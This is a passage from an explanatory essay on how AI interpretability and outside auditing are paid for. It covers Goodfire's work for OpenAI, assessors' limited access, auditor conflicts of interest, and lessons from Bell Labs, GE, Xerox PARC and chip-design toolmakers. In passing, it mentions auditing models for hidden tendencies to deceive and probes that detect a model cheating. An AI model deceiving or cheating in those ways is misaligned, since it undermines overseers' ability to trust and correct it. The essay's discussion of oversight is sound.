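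### Why Goodfire's part looks like contract work

Goodfire's assignment is mainly to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment. OpenAI says its own researchers are the primary audience and will use the findings to improve safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that this looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting help with interpretability. The work also closely resembles what Goodfire sells to other customers, since Goodfire lists interpretable training pipelines among its platform's uses.

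Contract work can make models safer. Engineers who find the cause of an unwanted behavior during training may do more good than an auditor who describes it a year later. Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. But a client who hires a consultant to improve a product can keep an embarrassing result private, and part of an auditor's job is to prevent that. Goodfire has a commercial reason to please OpenAI, which reportedly considered buying it a few months earlier.

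The roles would conflict more sharply if Goodfire had to certify a model it had helped to train. Accountants face the same problem when they design a company's accounts and then audit them, and American law prohibits them from doing both for a listed company. A similar rule for AI would make a firm like Goodfire choose, for each developer, between selling training tools and selling audits. The training work would probably be the larger business, so a strict rule could leave auditors with fewer interpretability specialists.

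### Less access than Altman promised

Altman had spoken of "employee-like access", but Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, argues that the assessors have much less. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, she points out that none of them can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging service, and that only two seem free to speak to employees. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantial conversation, which could easily discourage someone with a complaint about the company.

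Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI fired, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He may well resent the company, but he knows the subject because he was its technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Transluce, which has no such grievance, says its own arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-level access.

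Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the teams and chooses which staff they may interview. It also notes that METR's project is narrower than the one METR proposed in October, a point OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote. METR's earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how narrow access can limit an inquiry. The three investigators, two of them from METR, had six days on site and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though they acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers.

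OpenAI replies that embedded evaluations have no common standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The company also says, according to Boise State Public Radio, that assessors may ask to speak to people outside the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says the assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims they are testing.

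The reply is fair for a first attempt, since no company would give outsiders every internal message without some preparation, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised more. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, had already recommended continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least quarterly and a clear way to escalate concerns. OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce includes a route for complaints, first to executives and then to the board's safety committee. But a six-week visit covers less than an eighth of a year, and a developer might train or deploy several important models during the rest.

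### What happens when the examined company pays

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Until about 1970 they sold these ratings to investors, but then they began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. One common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy to share a rating without paying for it. This spillover would have reduced sales to investors, while issuers would pay because they needed ratings to sell their bonds.

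Standard & Poor's began charging bond issuers in 1974, a few years after its rival Moody's, so economists could compare the two. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, looked at bonds that both agencies had rated. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than Standard & Poor's. After Standard & Poor's started charging too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase occurred where the agency had most to gain from pleasing the issuer, for example where it could expect a large fee. Higher ratings aren't necessarily wrong, since Standard & Poor's might have been too strict before, but this pattern suggests that the fees affected its judgment.

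The consequences became clear in the 2008 financial crisis. According to the American government's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. The agency's models also underestimated how far house prices could fall, so the conflict of interest explains only part of the failure.

Stronger evidence comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat required many factories to have an environmental audit every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year test of an alternative. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to the new system, while the other 240 continued as before.

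Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, instead of letting each factory choose its own, and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Soon after the audits, engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures were closer to the engineers' measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%, so the auditors missed at least 88% of the violations. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit.

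Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The factories also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much pollution varied between factories). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

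The researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the central pool. The repeat measurements and the random assignment may have mattered just as much. An AI assessor that only refuses the developer's money has adopted just one part of the reform.

An AI audit is also harder to check. An engineer can check a smoke reading by measuring again, but no instrument shows whether a model has a hidden tendency to deceive. The nearest substitute is to test auditors on models with known flaws, like the one Anthropic's researchers built. A regulator could mix such models in with real ones and reward auditors who find the flaws. This would show which auditors are careful, although an auditor good at finding artificial flaws might still miss natural ones.

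### Paying an AI auditor

If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the arrangement resembles Gujarat's old system. OpenAI's rule that payment never depends on the results prevents outright bribery, but an auditor still knows that it might lose the next contract if its report is harsh. A law could reduce this pressure by requiring contracts that last several years and that the developer can't end early. The developer would still have a reason to prefer interpretability that improves its models over interpretability that might delay a release. Funding audits this way may well bring in the most money for applied work like Goodfire's, and the least for finding faults that a developer would rather not know about.

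A levy would come closest to the reformed system. A regulator would collect a small share of every large developer's revenue, assign the auditors and pay them a fixed fee. A levy of 0.1% on the $35 billion in revenue OpenAI has forecast for 2026 would raise $35 million from that company alone. This would pay for 35 researchers at $1 million each, almost a quarter of Ho's estimate for the whole field. The levy could raise money much faster than auditors could find qualified people to hire.

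The shortage of people also makes random assignment difficult. If only four organisations can audit a model's internals and one of them helped train the model, the regulator can choose from only three. With so few auditors, each expects to be assigned to the same developer again. Gujarat's factories also had to let the assigned auditor in. An AI levy would need a similar legal right of access, or the developer could punish an unwelcome auditor by giving it less data instead of less money.

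If the state pays, the auditor doesn't depend on the developer for its fee, and the state can create its own team or hire outside experts. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and lets it request access to the model, including its source code. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, already tests models before release but relies largely on developers' cooperation.

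Having the state pay auditors also has weaknesses. A government that hopes to attract AI companies may not want to publish a damaging report about one of them, and a new minister can cut the budget. Governments also usually pay researchers far less than Anthropic or OpenAI can offer them.

A state or a levy-funded regulator can pay for a comparison that no single developer has much reason to fund. It could assign two teams to the same model, give only one of them the activations, and count the confirmed problems each finds on the same budget. If the team with the activations consistently found more, the regulator would have a good reason to require interpretability in audits. If it didn't, the regulator could spend the money on better tests of behaviour.

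## What do Bell Labs, General Electric and Xerox PARC teach about turning research into tools?

American telephone bills offer a precedent for a levy to pay for research. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The End of AT&T*, half a century ago a few pennies of every dollar people spent on long-distance calls went to the telephone company AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, and its manufacturing arm, Western Electric. Researchers at Bell Labs invented the transistor and the solar cell. General Electric's laboratory in Schenectady, New York, made light bulbs much cheaper to run, and Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California produced the laser printer and many of the ideas behind the personal computer. Like today's interpretability teams, these laboratories employed scientists whose work might not make money for years.

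### Telephone callers paid for Bell Labs

AT&T founded Bell Labs in 1925 and ran most of the American telephone network until 1984. Its local operating companies served callers and bought most of their equipment from Western Electric. *Bell Labs executives express concern over antitrust suit* (Physics Today, 1976) gives the laboratory's income for 1975.

| Source of income, 1975 | Millions of dollars | Share |
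|---|---|---|
| Western Electric | 320.2 | 48.8% |
| AT&T | 223.5 | 34.1% |
| Operating companies, directly | 62.5 | 9.5% |
| Government | 49.5 | 7.5% |
| Other | 0.8 | 0.1% |
| Total | 656.5 | 100% |

Western Electric paid Bell Labs to design and develop particular products. AT&T paid for all the research and for "fundamental development", the general engineering that comes before a product. AT&T funded this from fees that the operating companies paid it under a "license contract", each a small percentage of the company's revenue. It kept about half of the fees for its own general functions and passed the rest to Bell Labs.

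The operating companies could recover the fee from their customers. They were monopolies, so state regulators set their prices to cover approved costs and a fair return on investment. The regulators approved the fee, according to the National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006). AT&T's shareholders therefore risked little when the company paid for uncertain research, and no rival could undercut it by doing without a laboratory.

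Bruce Hannay, Bell Labs' vice-president for research, told Physics Today that Western Electric didn't pay for the basic research because nobody could say how much of a physics programme belonged in the price of a particular switch. Trying to work it out, he said, could lead to endless trouble over what to charge the operating companies. The fee avoided this problem because each company paid in proportion to its revenue, however the research ended up being used.

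In 1974 Bell Labs spent over $500 million on non-military research and development, or about 2% of AT&T's revenue. Most of this went to development. Research and fundamental development took roughly 0.7% of revenue, assuming AT&T paid for about 37% of the non-military work, as it did in 1975.

The monopoly also had drawbacks for customers. Until the government intervened, AT&T didn't let them attach other companies' equipment to its lines, and it adopted some of its own laboratory's inventions slowly or not at all. Callers, who paid for the research, sometimes waited years to benefit from it. *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* (Butler, 2010) argues that these delays helped make the research affordable, because a monopoly could space out disruptive inventions so that each earned an adequate return.

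### Researchers were not free to follow idle curiosity

Basic researchers at Bell Labs had no ordinary boss or assigned projects, but management expected their work to have an obvious bearing on the telephone business. The historian Eric Gilliam, in *How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right questions?*, calls this a "long leash, but a narrow fence". He writes that basic researchers made up only 7% to 18% of the staff, depending on the year and on who was counting. Most other employees had an ordinary boss and assigned projects.

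When John Pierce joined Bell Labs in 1936, he was told to do research on vacuum tubes, the devices that amplified signals before the transistor, and given almost no other guidance. He later called too much freedom "horrible". He learned from colleagues that they needed better tubes for amplifiers, so he worked on those, then turned to tubes for radar as World War II approached. Researchers also had to help any colleague who asked, and these consultations often gave them ideas for new research.

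Jim Fisk, a manager at Bell Labs, guessed that out of a thousand scientific problems, a hundred or so would be interesting, but only one or two would be truly rewarding for both science and the company. By that estimate, a researcher who picked an interesting problem at random would have a 1% or 2% chance of choosing a truly rewarding one.

The mathematician Claude Shannon, who rode a unicycle down the hallways, was an exception. Most such stories date from after he became famous for founding information theory. Before that he had worked on aiming guns, cryptography and carrying calls more efficiently, and he often advised engineers. When he left for a university in 1956, he wrote that he had always seen his freedom as a special favour.

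Still, in 1975 Bell Labs was paying for research in astrophysics, psychology and economics. Hannay said that management was generous in deciding what might be relevant, although it would not fund experiments in high-energy physics.

About a tenth of Bell Labs' staff were systems engineers, whose job was to match problems in the telephone network with people who might solve them. Bell Labs recruited them from research, development and telephone operations. They learned which parts wore out, what repairs cost and which technical problems were holding up the service, then identified the practical constraints on a solution before approaching a researcher. They also looked for uses for new discoveries. Gilliam illustrates the opportunities they sought with a plastic covering for telephone cables, which a Bell Labs executive liked to say had saved more than the laboratory's whole research budget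 for the decade. That figure may be generous, since the executive was a former chemist praising other chemists. Still, a physicist would probably not have found the problem by reading physics journals.

Systems engineers could do a lot of work before anyone built anything, as the mobile phone network shows. In 1947 two Bell engineers proposed covering an area with hexagonal cells, each with small antennas, so that distant cells could reuse the same radio frequencies. Suppose a company has 400 channels, enough for one powerful antenna to carry 400 calls at once across a whole city. If the company instead divides the city into 40 cells and splits the channels among each group of four neighbouring cells, each cell gets 100 channels and the city can carry 4,000 calls at once.

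Nothing much came of the idea until 1966, when AT&T heard that it might get more of the radio spectrum. Two systems engineers, Dick Frenkiel and Phil Porter, then spent most of a year working out how large a cell should be, how to split a crowded one, and how to pass a moving caller from one antenna to the next. They covered their office walls with maps and climbed ladders around the country to count hills. A third engineer, Joel Engel, joined them, and they calculated that the service would be profitable even if only people such as estate agents and doctors used it. Development engineers then drove thousands of miles to measure how signals behaved. The project required hundreds of engineering improvements but no great scientific discovery.

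### Shewhart's control chart

The physicist Walter Shewhart worked in the inspection department that Western Electric transferred to Bell Labs in 1925. Inspectors could throw away faulty parts, but the company wanted to make fewer of them. Supervisors often adjusted the machines when faults increased. If the increase was only due to chance, the adjustment could make the next batch worse.

On 16 May 1924, Shewhart sent his manager a short memorandum with a sketch of a chart that would help tell bad luck from a real problem. In the method he developed, an inspector regularly checks n parts and plots the share that are faulty. The chart has a line at the long-run average, p̄, and two limits at

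p̄ ± 3√(p̄(1 − p̄) ÷ n).

The square root is the standard deviation of the daily results if only chance is at work. For example, if an inspector checks 400 parts a day and 4% are faulty on average, the standard deviation is

√(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.98%,

and the limits are about 1.1% and 6.9%. On a day with 22 faulty parts (5.5%), the supervisor should leave the machines alone. On a day with 30 (7.5%), someone should look for a cause, such as a worn tool or a bad batch of wire. If nothing has changed, the results will cross a limit on only a few days in a thousand, so staff don't waste much time on false alarms.

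Mathematicians already knew the formula for the standard deviation. Shewhart turned it into a rule that an inspector could apply with a pencil and use to make a decision. A point outside the control limits doesn't show what caused it, just as a probe can detect cheating without explaining how the model came to cheat.

Even this simple tool took nearly twenty years to become common. Shewhart published a full account in 1931, but most American factories adopted statistical quality control only during the Second World War, when the military, a very large customer, promoted it among its suppliers.

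### How Bell Labs made the transistor and taught others to use it

AT&T needed a replacement for vacuum tubes, which were bulky and often burned out. In 1945 William Shockley, a physicist at Bell Labs, tried to build an amplifier by using an electric field to control the current in a thin layer of semiconductor, a material that conducts less well than a metal. It didn't work. His colleague John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were shielding the material inside from the field. Bardeen and Walter Brattain studied semiconductor surfaces, and in December 1947 they pressed two gold contacts, very close together, onto a piece of germanium. A small current through one contact controlled a larger current through the other. Their attempt to explain why Shockley's device failed had led them to a working amplifier.

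The first transistors were fragile, and no two behaved quite alike. Jack Morton led the engineers who prepared them for manufacture. Gordon Teal grew large, pure crystals of germanium, and Shockley designed a sturdier transistor that used them. Western Electric began production in 1951. AT&T put transistors into some telephone equipment soon afterwards, but it didn't open its first regular electronic exchange until 1965. Some of that delay was technical, and some may reflect the slow adoption that Butler describes.

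Other companies moved faster, with AT&T's help. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) describes how AT&T spread the technology. Bell Labs held a meeting in September 1951 for people working on military uses. In April 1952, more than 100 representatives of almost 40 companies came to a nine-day symposium on how transistors worked and how to make them. Over 30 companies then bought licences. Each paid $25,000 in advance, which AT&T deducted from later royalties. Royalties were 5% of a transistor's selling price in 1950 and 2% from 1953.

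AT&T was acting partly out of self-interest. The government had sued it in 1949 for monopolising telephone equipment, and charging a lot for transistor licences would have drawn attention to its power. Morton also hoped to learn from other companies' improvements. Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit, attended the symposium for his employer, Centralab. Sony bought a licence in 1953 and by 1957 had released a pocket radio that sold more than 1.5 million units.

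To measure the effect, Nagler and colleagues counted how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's transistor patents. They compared the transistor patents with others that had the same publication year, technical class and number of earlier citations. Until 1952 the two groups were cited at similar rates. Afterwards, citations to the transistor patents rose by about 135% relative to the comparison group. Companies that had attended the symposia increased their citations especially strongly for their size, though most of the additional citations came from companies that had not attended.

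Few inventions are as important as the transistor, so it is hard to find a fair comparison. The researchers could match only 72 of the patents, and some of the later inventions might have been made anyway, just not as soon. They also couldn't fully separate the effects of the licences and the teaching. Still, citations did not rise further after royalties fell to zero in 1956, so access to the technology seems to have mattered more than the price. An interpretability company that publishes a tool without teaching anyone to use it may be sharing less than it appears to.

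### What happened when Bell's patents became free

AT&T settled the government's lawsuit in January 1956 with a consent decree that required it to license all its existing patents without royalties and to stay out of every business except telecommunications. Three large companies that already exchanged patents with AT&T were not entitled to the free licences. The government had wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T, but the Department of Defense lobbied against this because it relied on Bell Labs' research.

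Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, found that the decree led to a lasting increase in invention, but only outside telecommunications. The figures in this paragraph come from Watzinger and colleagues' 2017 working paper on the same question. The decree freed 7,820 patents, about 1.3% of all unexpired American patents, and 58% of them were used mainly outside telecommunications. Already in the 1930s, a federal investigation had found that AT&T owned or controlled 9,255 patents but used only 4,225.

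The researchers again matched Bell's patents with similar ones and counted citations by other companies. Citations to the two groups followed similar trends until 1954. Over the first five years of free licensing, citations to Bell's patents rose by 17%, or about 1,000 in total. Citations from start-ups and individual inventors rose by 32%, compared with about 6% for large, old companies. Before the decree, a small company had to negotiate with AT&T and pay royalties of up to 6% of its sales, so it had more to gain from automatic access. Citations are an imperfect measure, since patent examiners add some of them and many patents never become products.

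In telecommunications, free patents made no measurable difference. Bell's operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a rival could copy Bell's technology but couldn't sell it to Bell's customers. Free interpretability tools are similarly limited when the developer of a closed model won't let outsiders use them on the model.

The decree also led Bell Labs researchers to put more effort into telecommunications, the only business AT&T could now enter. Any drop in AT&T's follow-on invention was too small to outweigh the gain elsewhere, probably because regulation still protected the company's income. A company without that protection might respond to a similar order by doing less research.

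### Langmuir and the blackened light bulb

General Electric paid for its laboratory from its own profits. It dominated the American market for light bulbs, so a small improvement could earn it a lot of money. Under the laboratory's first director, former MIT professor Willis Whitney, each research project had to improve GE's products or manufacturing.

William Coolidge developed tungsten wire for lamps largely by trial and error, as Gilliam recounts in *Lessons from history's greatest R&D labs*. Tungsten can glow at very high temperatures without melting, but it was too brittle to make into fine wire. In one attempt, Coolidge mixed tungsten powder with softer metals and drew the mixture into a flexible wire. When he passed a current through it, the other metals boiled away and left brittle tungsten, though it was the purest he had made. He eventually found a combination of temperature and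 metalworking that produced tungsten wire a hundredth of a millimetre thick. Within five years, 85% of lamps used tungsten.

Irving Langmuir was much more interested in gases and hot metals than in light bulbs. On his first day, Whitney told him to walk around and ask the practical staff about their projects. He could then study whatever he liked, as long as it was directly related to one of their problems. He chose the black film that formed on the inside of bulbs.

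Over about three years, Langmuir introduced different gases into bulbs, one at a time, and observed what each did near a hot filament. He found that bulbs blackened because tungsten evaporated from the filament and settled on the glass, not because an imperfect vacuum left gas behind, as was usually thought. Nitrogen slowed this evaporation as much as a hundredfold, so a bulb filled with the right gas would blacken less than one with a vacuum.

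But the nitrogen also carried heat away from the filament, so the bulb used more electricity for the same amount of light. Langmuir found that a thin layer of almost still gas surrounds a hot wire, so a thicker wire loses only slightly more heat to the gas, while its glowing surface grows in proportion to its thickness. Thicker filaments therefore gave more light for each unit of heat lost to the gas, and winding a thin filament into a tight coil had much the same effect.

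The resulting bulb used half a watt for each candle of brightness, compared with one watt for Coolidge's, and lasted three times as long as any other. A 60-candle bulb would use 30 watts instead of 60, saving its owner $3 over 1,000 hours at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Customers could see the benefit on their electricity bills without knowing anything about evaporation.

Langmuir's attempt to fix a product also led to new theory. Tungsten vapour condensed on glass in a way that didn't fit what scientists then believed, and his study of it helped found surface chemistry, the field in which he won a Nobel Prize. The lamps also carried a far smaller current than theory predicted, which led him to the space-charge effect, in which electrons near a hot filament repel those that follow. This discovery and further work by Coolidge gave GE a new kind of X-ray tube.

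Interpretability research can proceed the same way. Sparse autoencoders lost information in Google DeepMind's practical test, and that loss could give a curious researcher as good a problem as the blackening of light bulbs did at General Electric.

### Xerox sold the printer and others sold the computer

Xerox founded PARC in 1970 and funded it with profits from its patent-protected copiers. Management wanted the researchers to work out what offices would need in future, and gave them a lot of freedom. The researchers built computers for their own use, so they found many of the faults themselves. Difficulties arose later, when other people had to turn this work into a business.

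Gary Starkweather had the idea for a laser printer while working at Xerox's older laboratory near Rochester, New York. His managers discouraged it, so he moved to PARC in 1971. In a copier, light reflected from a page removes the electric charge from parts of a drum, and ink powder sticks to the parts that are still charged. Starkweather replaced the reflected light with a laser that a computer switched on and off as the beam swept across the drum. The rest of the copier could stay the same.

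Laser printing required a lot of computing. A letter-sized page at 300 dots per inch has 2,550 × 3,300, or about 8.4 million, positions where the laser must be on or off. The Xerox 9700, which went on sale in 1977, printed two such pages a second, or about 17 million positions. But Xerox already had the factories, repair staff and sales force for large machines that put powder on paper. Customers who printed thousands of bills or statements could easily see the value of speed, and the laser printer became a business worth billions of dollars.

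PARC's researchers built the Alto, a personal computer, in 1973. It had a mouse and a screen that could display pictures, and Ethernet, another PARC invention, soon linked Altos together. Xerox didn't sell a commercial successor, the Star, until 1981. Each Star cost more than $16,000, and an office needed several, plus shared equipment. Apple engineers had seen PARC's work in 1979, under an agreement that let Xerox buy Apple shares before Apple went public. Apple's Macintosh, launched in 1984, cost $2,495.

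The business scholar Henry Chesbrough traced 35 companies that grew out of technology from Xerox's laboratories. Many failed or stayed small, but those that went public were eventually worth more together than Xerox. A few very successful companies accounted for most of that value, so Xerox did not throw away 35 good businesses.

Chesbrough and Richard Rosenbloom (2002), in *The Role of the Business Model in Capturing Value from Innovation*, found that the successful companies had moved far from Xerox's way of making money. 3Com sold Ethernet equipment to owners of ordinary personal computers. Adobe's founders planned to sell complete printing systems, then found a better business in licensing their software to printer makers. If these projects had stayed inside Xerox, managers would probably have judged them by how they might help sell copiers, and the projects might never have become valuable.

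### Why large companies cut back their research

The break-up of AT&T in 1984 separated the operating companies from their parent and ended the fee that had supported Bell Labs. AT&T now had competitors, and its managers gradually moved research towards shorter projects. The operating companies set up a joint laboratory, Bellcore, but later sold it. The laboratories descended from the Bell System had about 1,200 researchers in 1981, 1,920 in 1997 and 1,570 in 2001, so anyone tracking only headcount would have had little warning that long-term research was in trouble.

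The shift away from research went far beyond the telephone industry. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2019) reports that research fell from about 30% of American companies' spending on research and development in 1985 to under 20% in 2015. Universities and start-ups took over more of the early science, and large companies bought or licensed what they needed.

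In *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (2018), Arora, Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi compared American companies' stock-market values with their scientific publications and patents from 1980 to 2006. Over that period, companies published less and investors placed less value on their scientific research, but the value investors placed on patents didn't fall in the same way. Companies still wanted inventions but had less reason to do the underlying science themselves.

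Gilliam blames the recession of the 1970s and short-sighted management in the 1980s. Short-sightedness may have contributed, but a 2021 study by Arora, Belenzon and Lia Sheer suggests that managers were also responding sensibly to who gained from the work. The researchers traced which patents cited each company's papers and found that companies did more research when their own inventors used it and less when rivals used it. Research spillovers to rivals are a serious problem for interpretability too, because published methods such as probes are easy to copy.

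### Do AI developers and interpretability start-ups meet the same conditions?

The successful inventions reached a business that could use them repeatedly and keep much of the gain. GE could put Langmuir's filament in millions of bulbs, and Western Electric could use a control chart on every production line. AI developers meet this condition for tools that make their models cheaper to run, since a better misuse filter saves money on every conversation. Most interpretability start-ups don't meet it yet, because they have to persuade customers one at a time. Goodfire's monitor on Baseten might change that if enough of Baseten's customers adopt it.

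Langmuir also needed about three years, and an employer that could afford to wait. AI developers have the money. AT&T spent 0.7% of its revenue on research and fundamental development. If OpenAI spent the same share of its forecast 2026 revenue of $35 billion on interpretability, that would come to $245 million, more than the $150 million used earlier as a rough ceiling for the whole field. But unlike AT&T, OpenAI has no regulator that lets it pass the cost on to captive customers, and its rivals can use whatever it publishes. Researchers at AI developers therefore have this time only while executives choose to fund it.

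Most start-ups lack long-term funding from investors who share their scientists' goals. Goodfire's latest funding round might last about two years, and its investors may not want what its scientists want. Gilliam cites Thinking Machines as a warning. The company built powerful computers for science with money from DARPA, the American military's research agency, and private investors. DARPA was happy with ambitious machines, but the investors needed the company to win customers such as banks and shops. Thinking Machines also spent extravagantly, and it went bankrupt despite much excellent engineering.

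Pierce thought Bell Labs succeeded because "someone depended on them for something, and was anxious to get it". The engineers who train and run a developer's models can depend on its in-house team in this way, but start-ups have to negotiate for that relationship. Goodfire's researchers will have it at OpenAI for as long as their agreement lasts, and Goodfire's customer projects offer something similar on a smaller scale.

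Bell Labs employed systems engineers because close contact is not always enough. Gilliam recommends about one for every ten basic researchers in a new organisation. At that ratio, a field of 150 researchers would need roughly 15. Google DeepMind's interpretability team now expects its researchers to choose a measurable task early, which is part of what a systems engineer would do. It is unclear whether any developer employs people mainly to search its products and training runs for problems that interpretability could solve. Goodfire's engineers probably come closer to that role when they work on a customer's problem, but they have an incentive to find problems that Goodfire can charge for.

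GE's engineers could measure watts per candle, which is how Langmuir knew his bulb was better, and Western Electric's inspectors could count faulty parts. Developers and start-ups have similar tests for detectors of personal data or cyberattacks, but not for detectors of hidden tendencies to deceive. Much of the work that matters most for safety therefore lacks such a test.

Finally, an invention has to suit its owner's business, unless the owner is willing to build a new one. Probes suit AI developers well because they can run alongside the models that customers already use. An explanation of how a DNA model recognises disease may suit AI developers as badly as the personal computer suited Xerox. Start-ups have an advantage here because they have less existing business to protect. If one of Goodfire's medical discoveries proves more valuable than its software, the company can change its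 main product again.

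## How have independent toolmakers and industry consortia fared?

Chipmakers once wrote their own design software, much as AI developers now build their own probes. In the 1980s they increasingly began to buy it from independent companies, which grew into a profitable industry. Chipmakers also pooled money for research through consortia. Later, some start-ups sold explanations of machine-learning models but gradually moved towards other products.

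### Chip-design software began inside large companies

In the early 1960s Pat Pistilli, an engineer at Bell Labs, was working on a missile-defence computer built from small transistor modules. He wrote a program that decided where to place the modules on a circuit board and how to wire them together. According to EEJournal's *A Brief and Personal History of EDA, Part 1* (EDA stands for electronic design automation), the program cut the time to design and debug a board from six months to one. A friend at IBM was doing similar work, and in 1964 Pistilli and his wife, Marie, held a workshop called SHARE (Society to Help Avoid Redundant Effort) for other engineers with the same problem. It became an annual conference, where engineers from rival companies compared methods for twenty years before toolmakers had a formal place to exhibit.

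Companies shared ideas there but kept their own software. Texas Instruments considered its programs a competitive advantage because they helped it produce a new chip design every week. AI developers are at a similar stage with probes. Anthropic and Google publish their methods, but each builds its own production system.

### A free simulator created paying customers

Engineers can't rewire a finished chip, so they need to predict how a circuit will behave before they manufacture it. SPICE, a program from the University of California, Berkeley, does this by finding the voltages at which the currents leaving each junction add up to zero. Suppose a junction connects to a 5-volt supply through a resistor of 1,000 ohms, and to ground through one of 4,000 ohms. Its voltage V must satisfy

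(V − 5) ÷ 1,000 + V ÷ 4,000 = 0,

so V is 4 volts. Transistors follow more complicated equations, so SPICE starts with a guess and improves it repeatedly. The early versions could handle about 25 transistors.

Laurence Nagel developed SPICE as a graduate student, building on a program he and his classmates had written for a course. In *The Life of SPICE* (2004), he suggests that it spread mainly because it was in the public domain from the start. Universities adopted it for teaching, and students who went into industry wrote to Berkeley for a copy to use at work.

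Other companies then sold improved versions, such as HSPICE, which eventually passed to Synopsys. By 2004, Nagel put the size of this business at several hundred million dollars. A free tool like Gemma Scope therefore doesn't rule out a business in paid versions, and people who learn on the free tool may later buy them. But Nagel thinks SPICE lasted because the need it met hardly changed in thirty years. Google DeepMind lost confidence in sparse autoencoders much faster. A company that spent several years perfecting a commercial version of an interpretability tool might find that researchers had already moved to other methods.

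### How Cadence and Synopsys started

By 1980, chips at National Semiconductor were becoming too large to design by hand. Jim Solomon, who managed a design team there, wanted to write software for his own group but decided it would cost too much for one chipmaker. He proposed a new company, with chipmakers as both investors and customers. National's chief executive backed him and became the first investor, according to EEJournal's *A Brief and Personal History of EDA, Part 4*. Solomon then visited about 20 potential partners in the United States and Europe. Only Harris Semiconductor joined at first, and Ericsson followed later. He founded the company in 1983, and it became Cadence after a merger in 1988.

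Synopsys grew out of a design-software group at General Electric. The group had written SOCRATES, a program that turned a description of what a circuit should do into a list of connected gates, the small switching circuits that make up a chip. It typically used fewer gates than a human designer. Aart de Geus, who worked in the group, recalled that people were very good at this with three or four gates, struggled with 30 and couldn't do it with 300. When GE lost interest in chips after a slump in 1985, de Geus proposed a separate company. GE promised $1 million of the $5 million he wanted, and he founded Synopsys in 1986.

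De Geus demonstrated the software at the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Sun's engineers supplied a circuit they had already designed, and within minutes the program produced a version that was 30% smaller and 30% faster. The engineers thought the result must be wrong, but after two or three weeks of checking they agreed that it worked. Goodfire could run a similar trial for a detector of personal data, but not easily for a tool meant to rule out hidden aims in a model.

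The companies also benefited from research they hadn't paid for. According to the Computer History Museum, work at Berkeley and two other universities stimulated the programs of this kind that Cadence and Synopsys sold in the 1980s.

### Why chipmakers began to buy their tools

A large chipmaker could afford its own software department. During the 1980s, however, chip factories began to accept designs from other companies, which might want only one special chip for a product. *Design Automation Technology Roadmap* (2015) reports that the need for commercial tools exploded as this business grew. If a program costs $20 million to develop and 200 companies split the cost, each company's share is only $100,000.

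Shared file formats made it easier for new toolmakers to enter the business. Engineers could describe a circuit's function in the languages VHDL or Verilog, move designs between systems in EDIF format, and store the physical layout in GDS, a format from the toolmaker Calma. A start-up could therefore sell one good program that worked with its customers' other software, without having to replace all of it. Chipmakers kept some of their own programmers. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, these in-house teams gradually moved to the most advanced problems as commercial tools improved.

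Interpretability companies don't yet have such favourable conditions. Only a handful of developers train the most capable models, and each can afford its own interpretability team. A toolmaker also can't simply move a probe from one developer's model to another's, because the same position in two models' activations usually represents different things. It has to collect activations from the second model and train a new probe.

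The history of chip design therefore suggests that toolmakers should sell first to the many businesses that run open models. Several may use the same model, so they can share the cost of studying it, and few have their own interpretability researchers. Rakuten is one such customer. The large developers might later buy routine tools and keep their own researchers for harder problems, as chipmakers did.

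### A steady 2% of chip revenue

Sales of chip design software have equalled about 2% of the chip industry's revenue for over 25 years, according to the industry website SemiWiki. Chipmakers spend about 14% of revenue on research and development, and roughly a seventh of that goes on this software. In the 1980s they spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, partly because it replaced labour. Since then, toolmakers' sales have grown only about as fast as their customers' sales.

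If OpenAI spent 2% of its forecast 2026 revenue of $35 billion on outside tools, the total would be $700 million. Goodfire might need almost 90% of that, $625 million a year, to satisfy its latest investors. Other developers would also spend money on tools, but Goodfire would be competing with suppliers of every other kind of tool. AI developers can also release a model without using interpretability, whereas chipmakers can't finish a modern chip without design software.

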